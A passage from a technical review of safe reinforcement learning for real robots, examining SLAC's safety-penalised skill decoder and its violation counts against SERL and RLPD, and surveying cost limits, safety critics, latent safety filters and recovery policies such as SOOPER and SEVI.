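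The comparison shows the effect of the whole style reward, which covers posture and smoothness as well as contact. The penalties that always apply do not include one for contact, so the robots trained without the style reward had no contact penalty. Lowering the style weight also weakens the contact penalty. A designer who wants the robot to avoid self-collision under every setting should include a self-collision penalty among those that always apply.

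Cathomen and colleagues then tested whether the skills helped a simulated robot cross rough ground to a target up to 15 metres away. As in SLAC, a new network learned to choose among fixed skills. The table shows the percentage of attempts that ended in each way.

| What the network controlled | Reached the target | Base collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints directly | 0.4 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
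| DIAYN skills, one factor | 3.4 | 0.0 | 96.6 |
| DIAYN skills, two factors | 3.9 | 0.1 | 96.0 |
| METRA skills, one factor | 30.0 | 37.8 | 32.2 |
| METRA skills, two factors | 9.0 | 59.3 | 31.7 |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 79.7 | 1.2 | 19.1 |
| A hand-tuned walking controller | 87.1 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

With DIAYN skills alone, the robot almost never had a base collision, but it almost never reached the target either. A low collision rate can mean that the robot does very little, so researchers need to report it with the success rate. The mixed skills did well on both, although their success rate varied widely between runs.

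On the real robot, an operator combined skills by hand, such as walking while tilting the body or turning while crouching. The paper reports no contact rates for these trials, so its table of unwanted contacts is evidence only about simulation.

Two further experiments in simulation were less successful. When the researchers rewarded the robot for moving a box, it often learned to ram the box, which would be unsafe on real hardware. The balance of rewards matters most in cases like this, because ramming the box is the easiest way to move it. In the other experiment, the robot had to explore an area full of obstacles, and it did not learn to avoid them even though it could sense how far away they were. Cathomen and colleagues suggest that it needed a separate reward for avoiding obstacles.

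The collision penalty in SLAC's table scene provides such a signal. But if the simulated scene has no obstacle between the robot and the whiteboard, the decoder is not penalised for moving the robot into the space where one will later stand.

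## Learning the task on the physical robot, and the violations measured

After the simulated training, Hu and colleagues copy the decoder to a real Tiago and freeze it. They then train only the task policy, which starts with random parameters and was not trained in simulation. They train it on the robot for 50 minutes on a task such as wiping a whiteboard.

### 600 decisions in 50 minutes

The task policy uses input from the depth camera and the sensors in the robot's body to choose a latent action, which consists of a value for each of the five factors. The decoder then moves the robot for 50 steps, or five seconds, before the task policy chooses again. A session of 30,000 motor steps therefore contains only 600 decisions.

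Together, the two networks form a single policy:

π(a | o) = Σ_z π_dec(a | o_dec, z) · π_task(z | o)

Here o is the task policy's observation, o_dec is the decoder's observation, and the sum runs over all 1,024 latent actions z. Only π_task can change on the physical robot. If no latent action makes the decoder send a certain violent command in a given situation, the task policy cannot learn to make the robot perform it.

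The price is slower reactions, because the camera influences the robot's movement only once every five seconds.

The reward for the real task again penalises large contact forces and any collision. At the whiteboard, the robot also earns reward for looking at the mark, moving towards it and wiping it off. At the table, it earns reward for looking at the rubbish, moving towards it and pushing it to the right place, and in one task for holding a bag close to it. According to the pseudocode, the program adds up each of these terms over the 50 steps, so the task policy can learn that a latent action led to a collision, but not when the collision happened.

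The physical robot still learns partly from its own collisions. The penalty in simulation should make them rare, and the penalty on the physical robot should train the task policy to avoid latent actions that still cause them.

### Learning from so little experience

The learning algorithm is a version of soft actor-critic. It stores every decision with its outcome. After each latent action, it updates the networks ten times, each time on 64 stored decisions drawn at random, so it uses each decision hundreds of times on average over a session. Reusing data this heavily can make a network memorise its few experiences instead of learning from them. The usual remedies did not help here, but Hu and colleagues found that reducing the batch from 256 decisions to 64 did.

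Soft actor-critic normally outputs continuous numbers, but SLAC's task policy chooses among four values. During updates, a technique called Gumbel-softmax replaces this choice with a weighted mixture of the four values, so the algorithm can calculate whether shifting a little weight towards one of them would raise the expected reward.

Like DUSDi, the algorithm splits the Q-function. It uses one Q-function for each term of the task reward and masks the factors that do not affect that term. For example, the Q-function for looking at the mark never receives the force factor, so it cannot wrongly credit pressing hard.

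The settings include a warm-up of 60 samples. If each sample is one latent action, the robot spends its first five minutes choosing roughly at random from its practised movements. It keeps exploring afterwards because the task policy gets a small bonus for varied choices. The decoder had no such bonus in training, so the exploration comes mainly from trying different behaviours and much less from noise in the motor commands.

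### Why safety should carry over

Suppose that any latent action, started from any state the robot reaches, leads to a violation with a probability of at most ε. Counting no more than one violation per latent action, the expected number in a session is then

E[violations] ≤ 600 ε

With ε at one in a thousand, that would be at most 0.6 violations per session on average. This limit does not depend on the task or the quality of the task policy, so it would hold even for a policy that is untrained or has a badly designed reward.

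Simulated training does not guarantee such an ε, however, because it lowers only the *average* penalty over randomly drawn latent actions. An average of about one violation per thousand latent actions could mean that every latent action is slightly risky, or that 1,023 are completely safe and one drives an elbow into the torso every time. If that one were also the quickest way to reach a mark, the task policy would tend to choose it often until it learned from the real collision penalty to avoid it.

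A fixed set of latent actions has one clear advantage over a continuous range. SLAC's task policy can choose only from the combinations that the decoder practised, whereas a policy with a continuous range could request something far from anything its decoder practised. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) presents a two-armed robot whose 20-joint hands also move through frozen decoders, but with continuous latent actions. As safeguards beyond the decoders, the system clips the hands' latent actions to the range recorded in training and limits every joint to 10 degrees of movement per control step.

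Some evidence from another kind of robot suggests that safe behaviour can transfer to the real world better than skill does. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports on a wheeled robot that learned in simulation to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Its success rate fell from 98.3 per cent in simulation to 90.0 per cent over 500 real trials, but its safety rate hardly changed, from 99.1 to 99.2 per cent. However, the laboratory matched the simulated layout, so the robot faced only obstacles it had trained with. Keeping a small vehicle away from obstacles is also easier than coordinating two arms that have to touch things.

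### What this argument assumes

The decoder can only have learned to avoid hazards that were in the simulated scene. This limitation matters least for self-collision, because the robot's own body is always in the scene. The simulated board and table roughly approximate the real furniture, and the simulation leaves out people and the other objects in the room.

The decoder's sensor readings also have to represent the same thing as in training. If the program that estimates the distance to the board instead estimated the distance to the edge of a nearby cupboard, the decoder would carry out a well-practised movement in the wrong place.

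Switching from one latent action to the next must also be safe. The decoder receives the previous motor command, and the change penalty discourages sudden jumps from that command. The robot's position at the switch is harder to control. One latent action can follow another in about 1.05 million ways, but simulated training contained only 200,000 latent actions, so the robot practised fewer than a fifth of these transitions.

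The training method may add to this difficulty. In the pseudocode, each stored step belongs to a single latent action, so the Q-function seems to value a movement as if that latent action would continue. A latent action that ends with the right forearm across the chest incurs no collision penalty, even though the next one may bring the left forearm to the same place. That next action alone has to avoid the collision, from a starting position that may have been rare in training. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* describes a precaution for a related kind of switch, in which a human operator takes over from the policy. The system blends the old hand commands into the new ones over two seconds.

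Finally, contact must have roughly the same effect as in the simulator. This is the weakest assumption for the force penalty, since simulators often miscalculate contact forces.

Hu and colleagues argue that SLAC tolerates small mismatches because the task policy can learn from real rewards which latent actions work. This is a good argument for task success but a weaker one for safety, because the policy learns that a latent action is unsafe only after it has caused a real collision or excessive force.

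### Four tasks and three other methods

Hu and colleagues trained the Tiago on four tasks. In two, it wipes a mark off a whiteboard with a sponge, once with free space in front of the board and once with a rubbish bin in the way. In the other two, it clears rubbish from a table, either by pushing it onto a tray or by sweeping it into a bag held in its left hand.

They compared SLAC with three other methods. The first was SERL, a software package for learning directly on hardware. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested it on single-armed robots in *SERL*. In this comparison, it had to learn from scratch using raw motor commands. The second was RLPD, an algorithm that mixes old data with new experience, which Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. The old data here came from a simulated version of the task. The third method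 trained a policy for the task entirely in simulation and copied it to the robot.

SLAC, SERL and RLPD each trained for 30,000 steps per task on the physical robot. The researchers counted safety violations during this training, then gave each finished policy ten attempts from different starting positions. The simulation-only policy did not train on the robot, so it has no violation count.

| | Whiteboard | Whiteboard with bin | Rubbish to tray | Rubbish to bag | Total |
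|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Successes in ten attempts** | | | | | |
| SLAC | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 33 of 40 |
| SERL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 40 |
| RLPD | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 of 40 |
| Simulation only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 of 40 |
| **Safety violations in training** | | | | | |
| SLAC | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| SERL | 8 | 22 | 6 | 9 | 45 |
| RLPD | 34 | 37 | 26 | 33 | 130 |

Over 200 minutes of training per method, SLAC averaged one violation every 40 minutes, SERL one every four and a half minutes and RLPD one every minute and a half. SLAC took 2,400 latent actions in that time, so about one in 480 led to a violation.

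SLAC also had the highest success rate in every task, so it did not keep its violation count low by doing very little. In the basic whiteboard task, an attempt counted as a success only if the robot also avoided collisions and large forces, so the nine successes there were safe.

The reality gap was large. The simulation-only policy had trained on the task itself, with simulated marks and rubbish, and still failed in 32 of 40 attempts. SLAC's decoder was far more useful on the robot, although it came from a simpler simulation without the task, marks or rubbish. Hu and colleagues did not report how often the simulation-only policy behaved unsafely during these attempts. That number would have shown how well simulated penalties carry over when the whole policy is transferred and not just a set of behaviours.

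### An obstacle the simulator did not contain

The two whiteboard tasks use the same robot, decoder and reward. The main difference is the bin between the robot and the board, which was not in the simulated scene. Comparing the two tasks is therefore close to a controlled test of what happens when a hazard is missing from the simulator.

The decoder cannot sense the bin, and the task policy can see it through the camera only when it makes a decision, every five seconds. A base driving at 20 cm per second can cover a metre in that time, so the task policy has to learn which latent actions keep the base far enough from the bin until its next decision.

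It learned this reasonably well, succeeding in eight of ten attempts. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the latent actions are robust to small changes in the scene. However, four of SLAC's five violations occurred during training with the bin, compared with one in the basic task. The difference might be due to chance. If a violation were equally likely in both tasks, at least four of the five would still occur in the bin task about one time in five. But one would expect an increase if the robot had to discover the bin by hitting it.

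SERL's violations also rose with the bin present, from 8 to 22, while RLPD's were already high and rose only from 34 to 37. SLAC therefore remained much safer than both, even with a hazard its simulated collision penalty did not cover. That penalty cannot have taught the robot to avoid the bin, so other parts of the method probably helped. The penalties on large and sudden commands apply whether or not an obstacle is simulated, and the real-world collision penalty could steer the task policy away from the bin after the first contact.

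This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method in a cluttered room. It also makes the experiment harder to interpret, because the same causes may partly explain the low violation counts in the other tasks, which would mean the collision penalty contributed less.

### How much the comparison can show

SERL's 45 violations and complete lack of success are little evidence of how it performs in the setup its creators used. Luo and colleagues worked with one arm and six numbers per action, gave the robot 20 human demonstrations for each task, and used a controller that limits the contact force whatever the policy requests. Their robot learned to insert a circuit-board component in 20 minutes and to route a cable in 31, and the finished policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each task. In the comparison with SLAC, the same kind of algorithm had to choose 17 numbers per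 action without demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues' description of this baseline does not mention a force-limiting controller.

The comparison is still fair in one respect, since SLAC did not receive demonstrations either. It shows that learning from scratch with raw motor commands works poorly on this robot, but not how SLAC would compare with SERL if SERL had its usual demonstrations.

RLPD's result is more surprising. SERL's learning algorithm is based on RLPD, so the main difference between the two baselines is the simulated experience. Adding that experience raised violations from 45 to 130.

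One possible reason is that the RLPD robot got further with the tasks. A robot that drives up to the board and tries to wipe it has more chances to hit it than one that moves its arms some distance away. The algorithm also gives the policy a lot of freedom. Half of every training batch comes from the old data, but nothing keeps the policy close to the behaviour in that data. Ball and colleagues chose this design so that the policy could explore unknown actions that might be valuable. They tested it on standard benchmarks, where a bad action could not break anything.

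The simulated data for RLPD came with the task reward, which presumably included the penalties for collisions and large forces. If so, RLPD also learned from simulated collision penalties, yet its robot had 26 times as many violations as SLAC's. This suggests that a simulated penalty protects a robot much better if the robot can afterwards use only the behaviours that the penalty shaped. However, the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because SLAC's safety reward also penalised large and sudden commands, and its task policy made one decision every five seconds, whereas RLPD's presumably sent a new motor command every tenth of a second.

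### What the violation counts leave out

Each violation count in the table comes from a single training session. If the true average were three violations per session, about 5 per cent of sessions would still have none, so the zero for the bag task is compatible with an average of up to about three. If the two table tasks are equally safe, their combined zero is compatible with an average of up to 1.5 per session.

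Random variation among independent violations cannot explain the gap between SLAC and the baselines. If SLAC and SERL were equally prone to such violations, a split as uneven as 5 to 45 would practically never occur. But violations within a run are probably not independent, because a robot that learns an unsafe movement can repeat it many times. Only repeated runs would show how much the counts vary from run to run.

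The success rates are also rough, since seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 35 and 93 per cent.

The counts do not separate violations by type or severity. An elbow hitting the torso, a sponge pressed too hard and a wheel touching the bin all seem to count the same. It is unclear whether leaning on the table for five seconds would count as one violation or several. The results table gives only totals, so it does not show whether the violations came early in training or continued to the end.

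The bag task is the most informative about self-collision because the robot's hands have to work near each other. The robot holds the bag in one hand and sweeps with the other, and it earns reward for bringing the bag close to the rubbish. It had no violations of any kind in 50 minutes. If the count included self-collisions, there were none in this task, where they were probably most likely, and at most five over all four tasks. The published figures are not enough to calculate how much SLAC reduced self-collisions, because the baselines' 175 violations might include many or almost none.

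### The missing comparison

None of the published experiments with SLAC removes the safety reward. Hu and colleagues tested three other changes on the basic whiteboard task: training the decoder without separating the factors, replacing the learning algorithm with PPO, and having the task policy decide ten times a second instead of every five seconds. All three changes slowed learning considerably, and the researchers reported only learning curves for these versions.

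A violation count for the version with faster decisions would have been especially useful. Its decoder had the same penalties, so the count would have shown whether committing to a behaviour for five seconds makes the robot safer or more dangerous.

To measure what the safety reward contributes, someone would have to train a second decoder with the same skill reward but no penalties, then have the robot learn the same tasks with each. The robot might damage itself using the unpenalised decoder, so it would be safer and easier to start by running thousands of random latent actions through both decoders in a different simulator and counting the collisions. Cathomen and colleagues' simulated comparison with and without their style reward suggests that the difference could be large.

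Researchers can also make such comparisons on a real robot if the possible damage is limited. Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026) trained a single arm to pick up blocks and open drawers in *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, TIGER, first trains the policy on human demonstrations, then rewards it for moving in the direction an imitation of those demonstrations would take. They counted a violation whenever the arm left a predefined safe area or its controller failed. They ran each method twice and reported the average and range.

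When trained without the preliminary stage, the robot explored more widely and had more violations, although it still learned faster than IBRL, a strong earlier method. This shows that the preliminary training itself made the robot safer. It remains unknown whether SLAC's safety reward does the same. Two runs are very few, though, and the violations here were departures from a safe area, which are milder than self-collisions.

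Low violation counts in the same experiments need careful reading, because a slow or cautious robot may also commit few violations. IBRL had fewer early violations than TIGER without its preliminary stage, partly because its robot was slower to engage with the task. DSRL, which like SLAC uses a new network to choose the latent inputs of a frozen policy, also had few violations. Asayesh and colleagues attribute this to cautious behaviour inherited from the frozen policy. But the demonstrations had shown only stationary sockets, and when the robot had to insert an object into a rotating one, DSRL succeeded in only 20 per cent of attempts, compared with 90 per cent for TIGER.

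DSRL's frozen policy came from demonstrations and SLAC's decoder came from varied practice in simulation, so SLAC may allow a broader range of behaviours. Even so, freezing the behaviour could make a robot safer by limiting what it can try, which has little to do with penalties.

### "Always safe" and the stated limitations

SLAC's five violations amount to 1.5 per hour of training, far fewer than SERL's 13.5 and RLPD's 39, but too many to leave the robot unattended if any of them could be serious. They contradict Hu's statement to AIhub that there is no need to worry about safety in the real-world stage because the action space is "pretrained to be always safe". On their project page, Hu and colleagues write that SLAC "stays safe during the entire training process", but also mention "minimal collisions", which fits the data better.

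Hu also told AIhub that the success rate was over 80 per cent on all the tasks. The average over the four tasks is 82.5 per cent, but the rate was exactly 80 per cent on the bin task and 70 per cent on the bag task.

The limitations that Hu and colleagues list in the 2025 version mainly concern learning and do not include the violations. One is a trade-off in how much the latent actions restrict the robot. If each latent action were a raw motor command, the task policy could learn anything the robot is physically capable of, but very slowly. A small set of latent actions makes learning faster but may leave out a movement the task requires. The length of each latent action involves a similar trade-off, since shorter ones give the task policy more control but require more decisions. Both choices also affect safety, because a larger set could let dangerous movements back in, and longer latent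 actions keep the robot moving for longer before it observes the scene again.

Hu and colleagues also note that the frozen decoder may be too coarse for delicate tasks. They suggest adjusting it during real-world training, but have not tested this. Adjusting it could improve safety if the decoder learned from real collisions and forces. But if it learned only from success at the task, it could gradually lose the safe behaviour it had acquired in simulation. The task reward penalises collisions but not large or sudden commands, so designers would probably want to keep using the full safety reward on the physical robot.

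They expect further gains from automating scene resets and the scoring of the robot's attempts, which would allow much longer training sessions. At SLAC's average rate so far, a ten-hour session would involve about 15 violations, unless the robot became safer as it learned.

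## Limits, safety critics and recovery policies during real-world learning

SLAC penalises collisions in simulation and on the physical robot, which discourages them but does not rule them out. Other methods set a limit on danger, reject risky actions before the robot takes them, or hand control to a separate policy that brings the robot back to safety.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose a robot has to move a sponge from its right side to a mark on its left. Swinging its arm close past its torso is quick and earns 10 points, but the arm hits the torso one time in ten. Swinging wide takes longer and earns 7 points, but never causes a collision. If the penalty for a collision is P, the quick route earns 10 − 0.1P points on average, which is more than 7 whenever P is below 30. With a penalty of 20, the best policy is to take the quick route every time, so even a robot that has learned perfectly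 hits itself in a tenth of its attempts.

A penalty of 40 would solve the problem for this task. But if the mark were further away and the wide route earned only 4, the robot would do better taking the quick route at any penalty below 60, so 40 would be too small. With fixed penalties such as SLAC's weights, the designer has to know the rewards and risks in advance, or choose a penalty so large that the robot may avoid useful movements too.

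Carefully tuning a reward that penalises unsafe behaviour does not always prevent that behaviour. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a simulated arm to lift a green block from between two red ones. They penalised it for knocking over a red block and tried various weights for each part of the reward. The trained arm still knocked one over in 36 per cent of 50 attempts, because it had learned to lift the green block even when doing so knocked over a red one.

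### A limit on the average cost

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, designers keep danger out of the reward and record it as a separate cost, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over many attempts, and d is the limit. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note that this separation prevents a robot from achieving a high score at the expense of harmful behaviour.

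Many algorithms enforce the limit by adjusting a price. They maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of attempts, they update it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d))

C is the average cost in that round, and η determines how fast the penalty λ changes. The penalty rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls when the robot is below it, so the designer no longer has to guess its value. In the sponge example, with a limit of 0.05 collisions per attempt, λ would settle around 30. If the wide route earned only 4, λ would automatically rise to about 60.

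However, the limit applies only to the average. With a penalty of 30 per collision, both routes are equally good, so the robot can take the quick one half the time. It then hits the torso in 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of its attempts, or one in 20, which is exactly the limit. Its average reward is 8.5 instead of 7, and ignoring discounting, this is the best policy that the limit allows. URSA's cost limit has the same weakness. A limit of zero would rule out the quick route, but if every useful movement carries a small risk, no policy that does the task can meet it.

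The limit also doesn't protect the robot while it is learning. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the robot makes 50 attempts between updates. At first it always takes the quick route, so each round raises λ by 100 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 5. It takes six rounds for λ to reach 30, and by then the robot has made 300 attempts and hit itself about 30 times.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) criticise earlier methods for producing safe policies only once training has converged. They also point out that a robot that learns about danger only from its own failures has to fail a few times.

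Some algorithms still exceed the limit at the end of training. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested two standard ones, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with a limit of 0.05 falls per attempt. Both met it on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that moves only in a vertical plane, but exceeded it on two four-legged robots. On one, a simulated Unitree Go1, CPO ended with 0.96 falls per attempt. The robot fell 37,364 times while training with CPO, more than twice as often as with ordinary PPO, which had no limit.

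### Rejecting an action before the robot makes it

A *safety critic* is a network that predicts how likely the robot is to reach an unsafe state after a given action. It learns from the equation

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

Here, I(s) is 1 if the state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. If the robot is already in an unsafe state, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the value predicted for the next step, reduced slightly by the discount factor γ. Each failure counts only once, so the value stays between 0 and 1 and can be read as a discounted probability of failure.

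To use the critic, a program compares each proposed action with a threshold ε and changes the policy π to

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The program draws several actions from the policy, discards those whose predicted risk is above the threshold and picks from the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The check doesn't use the reward, so a high reward can't make a rejected action acceptable.

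The discount factor, γ, affects how early the program can intervene. Suppose the quick route past the torso again has a 10 per cent chance of causing a collision, 20 steps after the start. With γ = 0.99, the value at the start is 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.082, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects the route immediately. With γ = 0.9, the value is only about 0.012, so the program lets the arm start and rejects the movement only when the arm is much closer to the torso, where it may be too late to stop.

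Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues introduced this form of the safety critic in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). They trained it where failures were acceptable, such as in a simulator, and then used it to restrict a robot learning a different task. Two earlier methods they discuss also learned to estimate danger, but did not transfer the estimate to a new task. SLAC has a similar two-stage plan, but transfers a set of behaviours instead of a prediction of danger.

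The critic's predictions depend on what the robot does after the action being rated. If most of the training data comes from an early, random policy, the critic rates even a careful action as dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on movements it had already filtered. They also favoured actions just below the threshold, since these give the clearest evidence of where safe behaviour ends.

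In the first of three simulated tests of the method, an agent with unsteady movements could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. When the threshold for an acceptable probability of failure was 0.05, the agent took the longer route, and when it was 0.2, the agent crossed the bridge. The threshold therefore determined the route, much as the size of the penalty does in the sponge example, but a designer can set the threshold without knowing how much reward each route earns.

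In the second, a four-legged robot first learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. It fell in about 5 per cent of attempts while learning the faster pace, and about three times as often without the critic. In the third, a five-fingered hand learned to turn a cube further than before. It dropped the cube less often than with any of the other methods, but ordinary soft actor-critic became better at turning it.

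Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the robot's risk stays below the threshold throughout learning, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exactly right, its training data must cover everything the robot meets in the new task, and every safe state must have an action that leads to another safe state. The last assumption fails when an arm is moving too fast to stop before it hits the torso.

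One way to allow for errors is to make the critic overestimate danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did this by raising the predicted risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowering it for actions already in the data. An untried action therefore looks more dangerous than a familiar one. They also adjust the threshold after each round of training:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F)

χ is the highest acceptable failure rate and F the rate in the last round. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.10 and F = 0.04, the threshold is 0.0006. If the robot fails more often than allowed, the threshold becomes negative. No probability is that low, so the robot has to take the least risky action it can find. Across five simulated problems, the method reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier ones.

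### A safety critic on a real arm

These experiments took place only in simulation. *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a safety critic of the same type on a real Indy7, a six-joint arm designed to work near people. A network converts data from a depth camera beside the table into a map of occupied space. It can keep parts of the table on the map after the arm hides them from view.

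The system predicts danger separately for the arm and its tool and uses the higher value. While this value is below 0.8, a conventional calculation moves the tool precisely to its target. Above 0.8, a learned policy steers the arm away from the obstacle quickly but less precisely. An update takes about 6 milliseconds on average, and the system sends 50 commands a second.

An operator can also choose which contacts count as dangerous. In "Engage" mode the gripper may touch objects, while in "Protective" mode the system treats the space around the gripper as part of the robot's body. The same trained system can therefore grasp an object and carry it past obstacles. A robot like SLAC's could use a similar switch when it moves from the whiteboard to the table.

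For the avoidance policy, Lee and colleagues kept four costs separate from the reward, each with its own limit. The costs cover arm collisions, anything too close to the tool in Protective mode, hand speeds above 0.5 metres per second, and joint speeds above 80 per cent of the joint's maximum. SLAC's formula instead adds danger and fast movement into one number. With separate costs, a designer can tighten the limit on collisions without slowing every movement.

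The critic and the policy learned entirely in simulation, with only approximate shapes for the robot and its workspace, and neither changed on the hardware. The experiments therefore show that a critic trained in a rough simulator can work on a real arm, but they did not test how well it protects a robot that is still learning. Delays in processing the camera data also limit the system. Processing took 7.9 milliseconds on average but 72.3 at worst, long enough for a hand moving at half a metre per second to travel almost 4 cm.

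### Failures that are hard to write as formulas

A program can check for a collision from geometry, but no simple formula describes when sweets will fall out of an open bag. Nakamura and colleagues developed *latent safety filters* for failures that people can easily recognise in a picture. They first train a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how each action will change it. They then label images as safe or failed and train a classifier ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. A third network learns the value

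V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[ V(z′) ] }

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is negative if the robot has already failed or if even its best action is likely to end in failure. In one simulated sequence, the red blocks had fallen over by step 28, and only then did the classifier detect a failure. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks had begun to tip and nothing the robot did could save them.

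The equation uses the best available action, whereas an ordinary safety critic evaluates safety under a particular policy. The same training produces a safety policy that chooses this best action. Before each step, the program predicts the result of the task policy's proposed action. If V would fall below a small positive threshold, the safety policy acts instead.

In the block-lifting test, Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with a critic like Srinivasan's at two thresholds. All the methods used the same task policy, which had learned with a penalty for knocking over blocks.

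| Safeguard | Lifted the block safely (%) | Knocked a block over (%) | Did not finish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training only | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent safety filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

With 50 attempts per method, the filter's six-attempt lead over the critic with the looser threshold could be chance. The stricter threshold had a much larger effect. It prevented only three more accidents but left the robot unable to finish most of its attempts, so a robot with such a strict critic would hardly practise its task.

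The researchers used the filter to keep a real Franka arm from spilling a bag of sweets. The training data was 1,000 sequences of random movement, 150 careful demonstrations and 150 in which the sweets spilled. A policy that had learned a bad way of gripping the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter also left a good policy's success unchanged and corrected a person steering the arm by remote control.

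None of these policies was still learning, so the filter's effect on real-world exploration is unknown. The world model's training data must also cover the movements the robot will need. In a test with a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the training data, and the filter then treated every position that required a right turn as unrecoverable. Demonstrating a failure 150 times is cheap when it only spills sweets, but would be expensive if it meant deliberately hitting a robot's torso. For self-collision, a simulator can supply the examples instead.

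### Falling back on a policy from simulation

Once a program has rejected an action, the robot needs something else to do. SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues developed, falls back on a cautious *prior policy* that can already do the task, though not very well. This policy can come from recorded data or from a simulator. The robot explores with a new policy, and the prior policy takes over whenever

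(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q_c(s, a) ≥ d

Q_c(s, a) is a deliberately high estimate of the cost that would follow if the robot took action a in state s and then switched to the prior policy. Suppose the limit for an attempt is 5 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 3. Ignoring discounting, it may take an action with an estimated later cost of 1.5, but if the estimate is 2.5, the prior policy takes over.

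To make the estimate cautious, SOOPER trains several networks to predict the results of actions and adds cost where their predictions disagree. The prior policy therefore takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations. As the robot gathers data, the predictions agree more and the prior policy intervenes less.

The new policy practises inside these networks, where collisions are harmless. Each imagined attempt ends where the prior policy would take over, and the new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The new policy learns to do without the prior policy only where it can safely earn more. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to find out whether they are really dangerous.

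Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The method also stayed within its limits in five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those of the simulator that produced the prior policy.

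With high probability, the expected cost provably stays below the limit in every episode, both during training and with the final policy, but this limits only the average cost. The proof assumes that the networks' range of predictions includes the truth, and that from any state the prior policy would incur no more cost than the best permitted policy.

The assumption about the prior policy is hard to satisfy for a robot with two arms. The new policy might hand over control with one forearm across the chest, a position the prior policy would never have reached by itself and may be unable to leave. Designers can reduce the risk of getting stuck by training the prior policy from many awkward starting positions. SPiDR, a method for transferring policies safely from simulation without further training, could also supply a more cautious prior policy.

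### Recovering when the prediction is uncertain

*SEVI* describes a recovery policy that only has to move the robot away from danger, without doing the task. In the hardware test, a Franka arm learned to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a socket on a computer's circuit board without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. People first steered the arm out of 200 near-failures by remote control. The recovery policy then learned to reduce the predicted risk while staying close to what they had done.

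SEVI's safety critic uses essentially the same recursive equation as Srinivasan's, but it also estimates how far its own prediction can be trusted. Besides the risk, it outputs three numbers from which a program calculates the uncertainty:

σ² = β / (ν (α − 1))

Here ν is the strength of the evidence behind the risk estimate, and α and β describe the spread of the values the critic was trained to predict. When the team gave the critic more examples from one region, the uncertainty there fell. The recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. The team chose these thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts, and kept them fixed during learning.

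Each method in the comparison learned on the real arm in three separate sessions of three hours. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success of the final policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SERL | 56 | 71 |
| Soft actor-critic | 49 | 61 |
| Soft actor-critic with a safety penalty | 37 | 70 |
| Ordinary safety critic with recovery policy | 35 | 68 |
| SEVI without the uncertainty check | 32 | 66 |
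| SEVI | 15 | 83 |

Applying the penalty during real-world learning reduced unsafe events by about a quarter. The ordinary critic with a recovery policy did hardly better, although it used the same recovery policy as SEVI. The difference between its results and SEVI's came from when the recovery policy took over. Checking uncertainty as well as risk roughly halved the number of unsafe events, probably because a learning robot keeps entering situations that the critic's training data did not cover.

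The interventions did not slow learning. In one representative session, SEVI's success rate reached 84 per cent after 175 minutes, compared with 69 per cent for the ordinary critic, and each insertion took 7.6 seconds instead of 11.4. The recovery policy intervened less as the robot improved.

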